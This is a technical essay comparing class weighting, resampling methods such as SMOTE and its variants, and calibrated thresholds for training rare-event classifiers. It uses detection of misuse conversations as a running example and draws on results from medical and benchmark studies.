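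XGBoost's documentation suggests the number of negative items divided by the number of positive ones as a typical value for scale_pos_weight. For the million conversations, that is 9,999. An operator who accepts this value and keeps the default threshold in effect treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. A perfectly trained model would then flag every conversation with a probability of misuse above 0.01%, which is the average across the million.

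## The case for resampling the training data

Weighting a misuse example more heavily usually has the same effect as adding copies of it. Advocates of resampling object that in both cases a learner can fit the example by memorising it. They propose creating new examples that resemble the real ones, or training on fewer benign examples, so that the learner treats a wider region around the known cases as misuse.

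### Copying and discarding

Random oversampling copies randomly chosen misuse examples until the class reaches a chosen size. A decision tree divides items into boxes (its leaves) by a series of tests on their features. Copying, like a large class weight in XGBoost, can lift a single misuse example over the minimum size for a leaf. The tree can then draw a tiny box around that one point and label everything near it benign. Its training error falls, but a new misuse item that differs slightly from the old one lands outside the box.

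*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) uses mammogram data to compare copying rare examples with its own method of creating synthetic ones, which the next part describes. With heavy copying, the decision trees grew much larger and recognised fewer of the rare cases than with synthetic examples.

Most text classifiers today are neural networks, which train on small batches of examples. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a random batch of 64 conversations contains misuse about once in 156 batches. Class-balanced sampling instead fills half of every batch with misuse. Over the 15,625 batches needed to process a million conversations, each of the 100 misuse conversations then appears about 5,000 times, so the network can easily memorise it. Square-root sampling is a compromise. It draws each class in proportion to the square root of its size, so misuse makes up about 1%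 of the items and each misuse conversation appears about 100 times.

The timing of balancing also matters. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of resampling methods, describes two papers on deep networks whose methods got better results by delaying it. One method introduced class weights only late in training. The other trained the network on the natural mix of classes, then retrained only its final classifier on balanced samples.

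Random undersampling keeps all the misuse examples and discards benign ones at random. This makes training much faster, but the classifier cannot learn from the discarded examples. Suppose an operator keeps 100 of the 999,900 benign conversations in the running example. If one benign conversation in 1,000 is a security professional asking about malware, the full data contain about 1,000 of them, but a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. A classifier trained on a sample with none has no examples to help it distinguish these conversations from misuse. If it flags all 1,000, its precision is at most about 9%, even if it finds every case of misuse and makes no other mistakes.

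### SMOTE

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new rare examples between existing ones. It treats each example as a list of numbers, its features, and repeats three steps:

1. Take a rare example x.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the other rare examples, usually five, and pick one of them, x′, at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and add the point x + λ(x′ − x) to the training set as a new rare example.

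In the paper's own illustration, x is (6, 4) and x′ is (4, 3). The difference between them is (−2, −1). If λ is 0.3, the new point is (6, 4) + 0.3 × (−2, −1) = (5.4, 3.7). If λ is 0.5, it is the midpoint, (5, 3.5). Every new point lies on the line between the two originals. (The paper's pseudocode actually draws a separate λ for each feature. With 0.2 for the first feature and 0.9 for the second, it gives (5.6, 3.1), which is off the line. Later accounts use a single λ.)

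A tree trained on many copies of (6, 4) and (4, 3) can fit them with two tiny boxes. Once several synthetic points lie between them, the simplest fit is a single box that spans 4 to 6 on the first feature and 3 to 4 on the second. The tree will then label a new item at (4.8, 3.4) as misuse, although it matches neither original. This is an improvement only if the items in this region are misuse.

Chawla and colleagues tested SMOTE on nine data sets with three kinds of learner. They mainly compared undersampling alone with SMOTE followed by undersampling, using C4.5 decision trees for both. For each method, they trained trees with increasing amounts of undersampling and plotted recall against the false-positive rate. The area under this curve, the ROC AUC, is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the mammography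 data, which contain 260 calcifications (a possible sign of cancer) and 10,923 other samples, the AUC was 0.926 for undersampling alone and 0.933 when SMOTE first added four synthetic calcifications for each real one.

SMOTE also did better on the seven other data sets for which the paper gives areas, but by no more than 0.008. These gains are for the best amount of SMOTE on each data set, chosen after seeing the results. On the oil-spill data, which had only 41 positives, four of the five amounts did worse than undersampling alone, one of them by 0.036.

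Chawla and colleagues also compared SMOTE with a moved threshold. They varied the threshold of an ordinary C4.5 tree from 0.5 down to 0, and SMOTE with undersampling did better over the whole range. This is direct evidence that resampling can improve the ranking itself. But they made this comparison on only one data set, of spoken sounds, where the rarer class made up 29% of the examples. A single C4.5 tree is also a weak baseline, because it gives every item in a leaf the same score, so there are few distinct thresholds to choose from.

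### Borderline-SMOTE, ADASYN and the many variants

SMOTE creates the same number of synthetic points for every rare example. Two well-known variants concentrate the points near the boundary between classes, on the theory that examples there are the hardest to classify.

ADASYN, short for adaptive synthetic sampling, counts how many of each rare example's nearest neighbours in the whole training set are benign, and creates new points from each example in proportion to that count. Borderline-SMOTE creates points only from rare examples for which at least half of the neighbours, but not all, are benign. It treats an example with only benign neighbours as noise. One version also interpolates towards benign neighbours, but at most halfway, so the new point stays closer to the rare example.

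Suppose the training set has three misuse examples and the operator wants 48 synthetic ones. With five neighbours each, the methods distribute them as follows:

| Misuse example | Benign neighbours out of 5 | SMOTE | ADASYN | Borderline-SMOTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 16 | 18 | 48 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The variants differ most on example A, for which ADASYN generates more points than for any other example and Borderline-SMOTE generates none. In misuse detection, an isolated example like A could be a mislabelled benign conversation or the first sign of a new kind of attack. ADASYN would make a labelling error much worse, while Borderline-SMOTE would add no examples of a new attack. Someone has to read the conversation to find out which it is, because the positions of the points don't provide enough information.

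Researchers have published many other variants of SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues examined 37 methods, including SMOTE itself, and found that the variants all change some of the same six choices, such as which examples to start from and where to place the new point. In the papers that proposed new methods, the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. However, about half of the studies they audited used results on the evaluation data to choose the new method's settings or the amount of resampling. One paper tried 294 configurations of its own method and two of SMOTE.

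Intharah and colleagues then ran SMOTE and nine of the simpler variants, including ADASYN, under the same conditions on 42 tasks. With random forests and gradient-boosted trees, every variant's median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002 in both ROC AUC and AUPRC. Differences on individual tasks were larger, so a variant might suit a particular data set better, but there is little reason to expect that in advance.

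### Resampling inside boosting

Resampling can also take place inside boosting, with a new selection of examples for each weak learner. *SMOTEBoost* (Chawla, Lazarevic and colleagues, 2003) starts each round by using SMOTE to create a different set of synthetic rare examples. It trains the next weak learner on the real and synthetic examples together, then measures the learner's error on the real ones only and updates the weights as usual. Chawla and colleagues argue that changing the synthetic examples makes the learners more varied, whereas AdaCost in effect only copies existing examples by raising their weights.

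They tested the method on four data sets with 25 rounds of boosting. The weak learner was RIPPER, a program that learns lists of if-then rules. Their main measure was the F-value, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. On the mammography data, with one synthetic example for each real one wherever SMOTE was used, the results were:

| Method | Recall | Precision | F-value |
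| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RIPPER alone | 48.1% | 74.7% | 58.1 |
| SMOTE, then RIPPER | 58.0% | 65.0% | 61.3 |
| AdaCost, cost factor 2 | 59.8% | 69.1% | 63.0 |
| Boosting alone | 59.1% | 77.1% | 66.9 |
| SMOTE once, then boosting | 60.2% | 76.2% | 67.3 |
| SMOTEBoost | 61.7% | 76.6% | 68.4 |

Most of the improvement over a single classifier came from boosting. Adding SMOTE to every round detected about seven more of the 260 calcifications and produced about three more false alarms. This is a good but small net gain, and it depended on the amount of SMOTE. With five synthetic examples for each real one, the F-value fell to 65.6, below that of boosting alone.

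Chawla and colleagues conclude that SMOTEBoost beats AdaCost, but AdaCost scored slightly higher on the rarest class in their study, network attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. AdaCost reached an F-value of 89.3, SMOTEBoost 88.8, and boosting alone 84.8. Chawla and colleagues did not try boosting with a lower threshold, which might have produced some of the same gain in recall.

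RUSBoost, published in 2010, uses undersampling instead. In each round, it trains the weak learner on all the rare examples and a random selection of the common ones, often equal in number. It then tests the learner on the full training set and updates all the weights. A benign item that the learner wrongly flagged therefore gains weight even if it was left out of that round's training, and it counts for more if a later round selects it. *Progressive Boosting for Class Imbalance* (Soleymani, Granger and Fumera, 2017) describes methods like SMOTEBoost as often more accurate but slow, because they enlarge the training set and search for neighbours. It describes RUSBoost as faster but says it loses information.

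The loss is severe when misuse is very rare. With 100 misuse conversations and 50 rounds, RUSBoost trains on at most 5,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations, or 0.5%. This is far better than a single sample of 100, and the security professionals in the earlier example would probably appear about five times. But a benign group a tenth as common would still probably be missing from most or all rounds. Other methods use every benign example by dividing them into separate subsets and training each learner on a different one. With subsets of 100, that would take about 10,000 learners. Soleymani and colleagues instead add the subsets gradually to a growing pool, and draw mainly on the newest subset and on examples that earlier learners got wrong.

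### What lies between two texts

The argument for SMOTE depends on the assumption that a point between two examples of the rare class also belongs to that class. This is plausible for measurements such as the size and brightness of a spot on a mammogram, but much less plausible for text.

A classifier needs numbers, so each text must first be converted into a list of them. In 2002, Chawla and colleagues suggested applying SMOTE to documents represented by word counts. If one message contains the word "password" once and another doesn't contain it, a synthetic example halfway between them has a count of 0.5, which no real message can have. Newer systems use sentence embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A point between two embeddings may not be the embedding of any possible sentence. Many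 models scale every embedding to a length of 1. The midpoint of two such embeddings 60 degrees apart has a length of 0.87, which no real text's embedding can have. A classifier could then learn to recognise synthetic examples by their length, which wouldn't help it classify real traffic.

Even when a synthetic point corresponds to a sentence, the sentence may be benign. For example, a frightened person's question about how to find spyware on their own phone could plausibly lie between a threat to a former partner and a request for software to spy on someone's phone. SMOTE would label the question misuse. Using only near neighbours reduces this risk but requires enough examples of each kind of misuse. If a training set has 40 misuse examples, four of each of ten kinds, each example has only three others of its own kind. At least two of its five nearest neighbours must then be of other kinds,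 so at least 40% of the synthetic points will lie between kinds.

Chawla and colleagues had the same problem with non-text data. One data set came from a simulation of a can being crushed, where the rare class was the part of the can under pressure. Interpolation could create points beneath the surface of the can, which did not belong to that class. A small amount of SMOTE helped slightly, but every larger amount did worse than undersampling alone. On census data, SMOTE did no better than undersampling, and they suspected that its synthetic points overlapped with the common class.

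The number of features causes a further difficulty. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, studied data with far more features than examples. With so many features, a rare example's nearest neighbours are hardly more similar to it than any other rare example is. SMOTE then in effect averages two unrelated points. If each feature has variance σ², a synthetic point has variance

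((1 − λ)² + λ²)σ²,

which averages ⅔σ² over all values of λ. The synthetic points are therefore closer to the centre than the real ones, and so closer to everything else. For a new item from the same distribution, the average squared distance per feature is 2σ² to a real example but only 1⅔σ² to a synthetic one. The typical distance is about 9% shorter.

A 9% difference in distance hardly matters with two features, because distances vary so much, but with thousands of features nearly all distances are about the same, so 9% decides which example is nearest. In one simulation, Blagus and Lusa generated 80 samples of pure noise and assigned 36 of them to the rarer class. With 300 features, the nearest neighbour of any new item was a synthetic point.

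The consequences appeared in real data on 247 breast tumours, with measurements of 22,283 genes. The task was to identify the 34 tumours without estrogen receptors. The classifier gave each tumour the most common label among its five nearest neighbours.

| Treatment | Rare class correct | Common class correct | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.5% | 97.2% | 0.772 |
| SMOTE | 98.4% | 13.2% | 0.671 |
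| Moved threshold | 70.6% | 78.9% | 0.772 |

SMOTE greatly increased recall, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 87% and made the ranking worse. Undersampling improved the ranking score to 0.861. SMOTE helped this kind of classifier when Blagus and Lusa first reduced the data to the 40 most informative features. For most other classifiers, it had little effect on high-dimensional data, partly because it does not change the rare class's average.

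These results may not carry over fully to sentence embeddings, where distances are meant to reflect meaning and paraphrases are close together. But synthetic points between two paraphrases are nearly copies of them, so interpolation then has the same problem as duplicating examples. Interpolation is most useful between examples that are different enough for the points between them to add information, but similar enough for those points to all represent misuse. A few dozen examples of varied attacks may include few such pairs.

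### Examples written by a language model

SMOTE was inspired by work on handwriting recognition, where researchers created extra training data by rotating and slanting images of real characters, keeping the same labels. Chawla and colleagues altered features instead of images because they wanted a method that did not depend on the application. With language models, operators can return to changing the data directly. An operator gives the model a real misuse message and asks for others with the same purpose but a different wording, language or pretext. A person or a second model then checks that each result is still misuse.

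Each example that a language model generates is at least a text somebody could send. Unlike copying or interpolation, generation also adds information, because the model has learned from other text how the same request might be phrased. It may therefore help with the shortage of examples as well as the imbalance. But any trick that attackers have invented since the model was trained will appear only in real examples.

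Checking the labels becomes more important as the number of generated texts grows. If an operator generates 10,000 texts from 100 real misuse messages and 5% turn out to be harmless, the training set gains 500 mislabelled examples, five times the number of real messages. A classifier can also do very well in training just by recognising machine-written prose if nearly all the misuse examples come from a language model and nearly all the benign ones from people. Developers can remove much of this clue by having the same model write benign examples too, and some generate both classes from written rules.

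Intharah and colleagues counted 418 papers since 2023 that propose a learned generator for rare classes, compared with 13 before 2018. Most of the evidence they review concerns tabular data, for which some researchers train language models to write new rows. They found no study that compared learned generators with both SMOTE and no resampling on many data sets while also using strong learners and checking the resulting probabilities. So although there are arguments for generated text over interpolation, its advantages are hard to quantify.

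The review describes a check that would work for generated text as well as for SMOTE. The researcher hides some of the common examples, generates synthetic rare examples from the remaining data, and counts how many of the synthetic examples are closer to a hidden common example than to any other real example. A high count suggests that the generator is producing benign items labeled as misuse. Only six of the 71 studies in the review directly examined their synthetic data in any way.

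Synthetic examples can also spoil the evaluation. If an operator generates them before setting aside a test set, the training data will contain variations on test examples, and the classifier will seem to recognise misuse that it has in effect already seen. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied resampling to practical problems and found this mistake in 46. In research on premature birth, more than 20 studies had reported nearly perfect predictions, but performance collapsed when other researchers split the data before resampling. A language model's paraphrase of a test message would cause the same problem and be harder to spot than a copy.

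A provider might also want to publish synthetic misuse examples in place of real ones, since outside researchers have so little data. SMOTE is unsuitable for this because its points lie on straight lines between real examples, so anyone with the data can find real examples by looking for places where several lines meet. Intharah and colleagues used an attack of this kind to recover 85% of the real rare records on average, and all of them when the common class was at least 20 times as large. A language model might also reveal the messages it was asked to vary, so a provider would have to test each generator for this.

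## The case for ordinary training with a calibrated threshold

The third approach trains an ordinary classifier on the natural mix of traffic and accounts for the costs of errors only when setting the threshold. Reweighting adds nothing if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and advocates of this approach would rather correct inaccurate probabilities directly.

### Rebalancing as a change of threshold

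The argument rests on a theorem that Elkan published in 2001. People often rebalanced their training sets to allow for unequal costs, but according to Elkan nobody had published the general formula for doing it correctly. The formula is easiest to derive with odds, which are the probability that an item is misuse divided by the probability that it is benign. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for an item x are

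(frequency of x among misuse / frequency of x among benign items) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)).

Rebalancing changes only the second factor. Multiplying the number of benign training examples by m divides every item's odds by m. Suppose the costs call for a threshold of p*, but the learning program always uses p₀. The two give the same decisions if

m = p*/(1 − p*) × (1 − p₀)/p₀.

With the default of p₀ = 0.5, this reduces to cFP/cFN. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the operator should keep one benign example in 1,000, or keep them all and give each a thousandth of the weight. In the running example of a million conversations with 100 cases of misuse, keeping one in 1,000 leaves about 1,000 benign conversations, or ten for each case of misuse. Balancing the classes completely would imply a cost ratio of 9,999, the same as XGBoost's suggested weight.

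The theorem concerns true probabilities, so its proof that rebalancing is equivalent to moving the threshold covers only a perfect learner. Elkan also examined how ordinary learning methods respond to rebalancing. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so a new class mix changes only its estimate of prevalence. A decision tree chooses the tests that best separate the classes. Elkan proved that when separation is measured using √(p(1 − p)), the tree chooses the same tests whatever the class mix, and argued that the mix usually has little effect under similar measures.

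Pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown, is much more sensitive to the mix. Elkan therefore leaves the tree unpruned and smooths the probability at each leaf, because a leaf with three items is too small to support an estimate of 0% or 100%. Laplace smoothing, a common method, gives a leaf with k positives among n items a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This can be too high when misuse is rare. A leaf with 500 benign conversations and no misuse gets a probability of 1/502, or 0.2%. That is twice the threshold for a cost ratio of 1,000, so the operator would flag everything in the leaf. Smoothing towards the prevalence instead of one half avoids the problem.

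Elkan's recommendation for these methods was to train on the data as given and compute the decisions from the resulting probabilities.

### Undoing a weight or an undersample

As with XGBoost's setting, a class weight of w multiplies the odds that a perfectly trained model gives by w. An item with a true probability p therefore gets the output

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

For an item with a 1% chance of being misuse and a weight of 99, wp and 1 − p are both 0.99, so the output is 0.5. The same weight changes other probabilities as follows:

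| True probability | Output with w = 99 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The order of the items stays the same, so the ranking quality does too. Anyone who knows w can recover the true probability from

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

Undersampling needs the same correction. Keeping a share β of the benign examples has the same effect on the odds as a weight of 1/β, so

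p = βq / (βq + 1 − q).

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analysed this distortion and derived a correction for it. If the operator in the running example trains on 100 misuse conversations and 100 of the 999,900 benign ones, the fraction of benign conversations kept, β, is about 0.0001. A score of 0.99 from that classifier means a true probability of misuse of about 1%.

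The correction assumes that resampling changes how common each class is but leaves the examples within each class representative. SMOTE breaks this assumption because it adds points between real examples. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) applied the correction to gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five data sets. Liu measured expected calibration error, which groups items by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual share of positives. The error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression, which learns a correction from data, reduced the error to 0.026.

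Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE's distortion of the rare class is responsible. This can explain only part of the result, because the same boosted trees already had an error of 0.082 without any resampling, and a formula that undoes a change in class frequencies could not have removed that error.

### Why boosting scores are not probabilities

AdaBoost's ideal score is half the logarithm of the odds, so in theory p = 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) turns a score f back into a probability. Nikolaou and colleagues show why that probability is unreliable. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds from each weak learner. A learner with weighted error ε contributes odds of (1 − ε)/ε when it votes for misuse, and the inverse when it votes for benign.

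A learner with an error of 40% contributes odds of 1.5 to 1. If 20 such learners all vote for misuse, the product is about 3,300 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. Multiplying odds is right for independent evidence, but weak learners often overlap. Three stumps that test for "malware", "ransomware" and "keylogger" respond to many of the same messages, and the formula counts that evidence three times. If all the learners are barely better than chance, the formula has the opposite error, and the product stays close to 1 to 1 even for items that are almost certainly benign.

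Nikolaou and colleagues expect the distortion to increase as the ensemble grows. It affects the original algorithm and all the cost-sensitive variants, so adding costs to the training does not correct it.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both standard repairs fit a mapping from the classifier's scores to the actual rates of misuse in a calibration set, which consists of labelled items that the classifier did not train on.

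Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(As + B)).

For AdaBoost, Nikolaou and colleagues take s to be the share of the total vote that went to misuse. If the best fit is A = −20 and B = 14, a vote share of 0.5 gives a probability of 1.8%, a share of 0.6 gives 12%, and a share of 0.7 gives 50%. To avoid extreme probabilities from small samples, the fit uses targets slightly inside 0 and 1. With N misuse items in the calibration set, each has a target of (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 0.97 when N is 33.

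Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration items by score and averages neighbouring labels wherever they are out of order. If six items have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 from the lowest score to the highest, the fourth is out of order with the third. Averaging the two gives the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it also fits noise in the data more closely. It is particularly weak at low scores when misuse is rare, because every item that scores below the lowest-scoring misuse item in the calibration set gets a probability of exactly zero, and no cost ratio would lead the operator to flag it.

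Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared these corrections for boosting in 2005. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the pair found that AdaBoost distorts probabilities in an S-shaped pattern, which Platt scaling is suited to correct. Platt scaling gave the best probabilities on small samples, with isotonic regression close behind, and calibrated AdaBoost beat every other model in the study.

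Platt scaling works less reliably on classifiers trained after undersampling. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that the method can recover the right probabilities if the original model's outputs are related to the true values by an S-shaped curve. A model that is well calibrated for its undersampled data doesn't meet that condition. Undersampling shifts the log odds by a constant, but ordinary Platt scaling treats a rise in the output from 0.50 to 0.59 the same as one from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the second is nearly seven times as large in log odds. The paper considers converting the outputs to log odds before fitting, and also replacing the straight line inside Platt's formula with a flexible curve.

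### Fifteen variants and three tests

Nikolaou and colleagues counted 15 distinct cost-sensitive variants of AdaBoost published from 1997 to 2016 and checked them against three theoretical requirements. The weights and votes should both follow from minimising the same loss, the ideal decision should match the expected-cost rule for any costs, and the method should avoid asymmetry swapping.

| Method | Single loss | Expected-cost rule | No swapping |
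| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaBoost with a moved threshold | yes | yes | yes |
| Cost-generalized AdaBoost | yes | yes | yes |
| AsymBoost | yes | yes | yes |
| Cost-Sensitive AdaBoost, AdaBoostDB | yes | yes | no |
| AdaC2 | yes | no | yes |
| AdaC1 | no | yes | no |
| CSB0, CSB1, CSB2 | no | no | yes |
| AdaC3, AdaCost | no | no | no |

Of the three methods that pass, one applies the costs after training, one builds them into the starting weights, and one introduces them gradually over the rounds. In theory, all three aim at the same decisions.

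AdaC2's compounding costs lead directly to false alarms. After t rounds, its ideal decision is to flag an item when

p > cFPᵗ / (cFPᵗ + cFNᵗ).

An operator who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm wants a threshold of 33%. With AdaC2, that operator gets:

| Rounds | Effective threshold | Cost ratio it corresponds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 32 |
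| 10 | 0.098% | 1,024 |
| 14 | 0.006% | 16,384 |

After ten rounds, the classifier flags everything with a probability between 0.1% and 33%, all of which it should let through under the stated costs. At the bottom of that range, each real case comes with about 1,000 false alarms, when the operator was willing to accept two. After 14 rounds, the threshold is below the average probability in the running example. AdaC3 has the same rule. An ideally trained model would make these decisions, and a real ensemble will follow them only roughly, but the error always leads to more flagging as training continues.

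The theory did not settle which methods would work best in practice, and Nikolaou and colleagues say that a good heuristic can beat a sophisticated theory. They tested 12 methods without calibration, plus calibrated versions of the three that passed the theoretical tests, on 18 data sets. They used 21 cost ratios, from misses being 100 times as costly as false alarms to the reverse. Each weak learner was a logistic regression on a single feature, with at most 100 learners in an ensemble. They set aside a quarter of each data set for testing and repeated the procedure 30 times. The calibrated methods had less data to train on because a third of their training data was used for calibration.

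The overall measure was the normalised expected cost, averaged over the cost settings. In this design it equals the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a program that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. Nikolaou and colleagues give the scores for each data set in a supplement, and these are three examples. Where two figures appear, the second is after calibration.

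| Method | Spam (3,626 items) | Credit (600 items) | Liver disease (290 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaBoost with a moved threshold | 0.222 → 0.146 | 0.224 → 0.213 | 0.273 → 0.249 |
| Cost-generalized AdaBoost | 0.198 → 0.154 | 0.222 → 0.216 | 0.245 → 0.249 |
| AsymBoost | 0.179 → 0.068 | 0.220 → 0.201 | 0.238 → 0.239 |
| AdaC2 | 0.209 | 0.232 | 0.241 |
| CSB2 | 0.215 | 0.237 | 0.245 |
| AdaC1 | 0.234 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
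| AdaCost | 0.411 | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Across all 18 data sets, the calibrated versions ranked above their uncalibrated counterparts, which ranked above all the other variants. Calibration helped most on the larger data sets, but it made two of the three methods very slightly worse on the liver data. AdaC1 was among the best methods on about half of the data sets and among the worst on the rest.

AsymBoost, which puts costs into training, ranked first, but Nikolaou and colleagues concluded that its lead came from the size of its ensemble. It always used all 100 weak learners, while the other two methods typically stopped at about 40 because they could find no more useful ones. When the researchers made all three use the same number, the differences in rank were no longer statistically significant, and AsymBoost's score on the spam data rose from 0.068 to 0.206. They recommended ordinary AdaBoost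 with calibration and a moved threshold.

AsymBoost can find useful learners after AdaBoost has run out of them, which is an advantage, at least with weak learners as simple as these. An operator who uses stronger learners may never reach the point where AdaBoost stops early.

The experiments also help explain why the moved threshold finished only fifth in Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro's comparison a year earlier. Nikolaou and colleagues found that moving the threshold without calibration did well when the two costs were similar but fell behind once one was more than about twice the other. Of the four representative methods they examined in detail, the calibrated version was best or tied for best on nearly every data set and cost ratio.

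### What scarcity does to calibration

Nikolaou and colleagues balanced every data set before they began, as Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro had. The balanced sets contained between 96 and 7,832 items, half of them positive, so the largest had far more positives than the 100 in the running example. The results therefore concern unequal costs, not the problem of finding a handful of positives among hundreds of thousands of items.

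Scarcity hurts calibration in two ways. The first is that calibration takes positive examples away from training. Reserving a third of 100 misuse conversations for calibration leaves about 67 for training. Even on balanced data, the calibrated AdaBoost did slightly worse than the other methods when the two error costs were equal, because it had less training data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest cross-validation, in which the operator divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so every misuse example can be used for both training and calibration.

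Liu roughly measures this loss on less extreme data. SMOTE raised the average ROC AUC of two kinds of tree ensemble from 0.850 to 0.867, and adding Platt scaling lowered it to 0.848. Calibration therefore lost 0.019 compared with SMOTE alone, slightly more than SMOTE had gained. Liu describes the loss as a negligible 0.002, but that compares the final figure with a model that used neither method. Platt scaling cannot reorder the items that one model has scored, and Liu attributes part of the loss to holding back 30% of the training data for calibration.

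The second difficulty is that the operator needs accurate probabilities where positives are fewest. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Suppose the calibration set contains 10,000 conversations with scores near that threshold, of which 10 are misuse. The estimated rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. An operator who intends a cost ratio of 1,000 could therefore be applying one anywhere from about 540 to 2,100. A fitted curve such as Platt's does not show this uncertainty, because it extends smoothly into regions where the calibration set has almost no misuse.

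How the curve is fitted also matters. Nikolaou and colleagues' pseudocode chooses A and B by least squares. Under squared error, predicting 1% for an item whose true probability is 0.1% adds less than a hundredth as much to the loss as predicting 50% for one at 60%. The fit will therefore lose accuracy at low probabilities in exchange for a little more in the middle. Platt scaling normally maximises the likelihood instead, which reduces this disparity to a factor of about three.

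### Inflated risks in medical prediction

Medical statisticians have studied these questions closely because doctors and patients act on the probability itself. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. It compared logistic regressions trained on the original data with ones trained on data balanced by undersampling, copying malignant cases, or SMOTE.

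Balancing hardly changed the ranking, with a ROC AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 for every version, but it made the predicted log odds too high by 1.3 to 1.5 on average. Elkan's theorem predicts a shift of 1.44, the natural logarithm of 4.2, because the training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one. A woman with a 20% risk would therefore receive an estimate of about 50%.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model found only 31% of the cancers. Results like this lead people to rebalance. Rebalancing raised recall to around 70%, with a false-positive rate of about 25%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 0.19, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave about the same recall and false-positive rate.

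If doctors used the rebalanced models with a threshold chosen for real probabilities, the inflated risk estimates would do harm. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit, which is necessary treatments minus unnecessary ones, with the unnecessary ones weighted by the relative harm that the threshold implies. The rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so treating nobody would have been better.

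The simulations covered 24 situations with events as rare as 1%. The median ROC AUC of the uncorrected models was never lower than that of the rebalanced ones. With 1% events, balancing raised the log odds by about 4.5 or more, again close to the theoretical value of 4.6. Subtracting a constant corrected the average risk in almost every case, but models trained with SMOTE, and to a lesser extent with copies, still gave risks that were too extreme at both ends.

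Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reject the argument that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate probabilities for the rare class, even when their overall calibration looks good. Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial website, quotes a 2012 paper that makes this argument. Byron Wallace and Issa Dahabreh reported in 2014 that undersampling improves the estimates for the rare class, using a Brier score computed on that class alone. Judging a classifier this way can make good probabilities look wrong. Suppose 100 conversations each have a 10% chance of being misuse, and ten turn out to be. A classifier that gives all of them 10% is perfectly calibrated, yet on those ten alone its scores appear 90 percentage points too low. Raising every score to 90% would improve the result for the ten but greatly overstate the risk across all 100.

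A more serious objection is that logistic regression is a simple method with little to gain from rebalancing. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included some of the same researchers, extended the simulations to random forests, support vector machines, XGBoost and RUSBoost. Rebalancing again inflated the predicted risks. But when events made up 2% of cases, every form of rebalancing improved the ranking of the random forests and support vector machines, while making that of XGBoost and RUSBoost worse. At 2%, the uncorrected models' predicted risks were right on average, but their calibration curves varied widely between simulated data sets, each of which had only about 36 events.

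Carriero and colleagues warn that recalibration often failed to fix the rebalanced models. However, they recalibrated only by shifting all the log odds by a constant, which cannot correct risks that are too extreme or too moderate. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can correct such risks, and in Liu's tests they reduced the calibration error of SMOTE-trained models to less than half that of models trained without resampling. The warning therefore applies more to the simplest form of recalibration than to calibration in general.

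Results from real patient data agree with the simulations. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained published risk models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class mix. Balancing the classes lowered the ROC AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. The rarest event, low blood sugar in intensive care, made up 1.85% of the cases, which is still 185 times the prevalence in the running example.

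Developers of resampling methods have mostly not checked for this damage to calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched 71 experimental studies of SMOTE and its variants, and none used a calibration measure to evaluate a method.

### Changing the threshold without retraining

An operator with calibrated probabilities can respond to a change in costs by changing the threshold, without retraining the classifier. Suppose a provider replaces account suspensions with a fallback, and this makes a false alarm a tenth as costly. The cost ratio then rises from 100 to 1,000, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. Nikolaou and colleagues give this flexibility as one of their main reasons for preferring to move the threshold, since every other variant in their study needs retraining for a new cost ratio.

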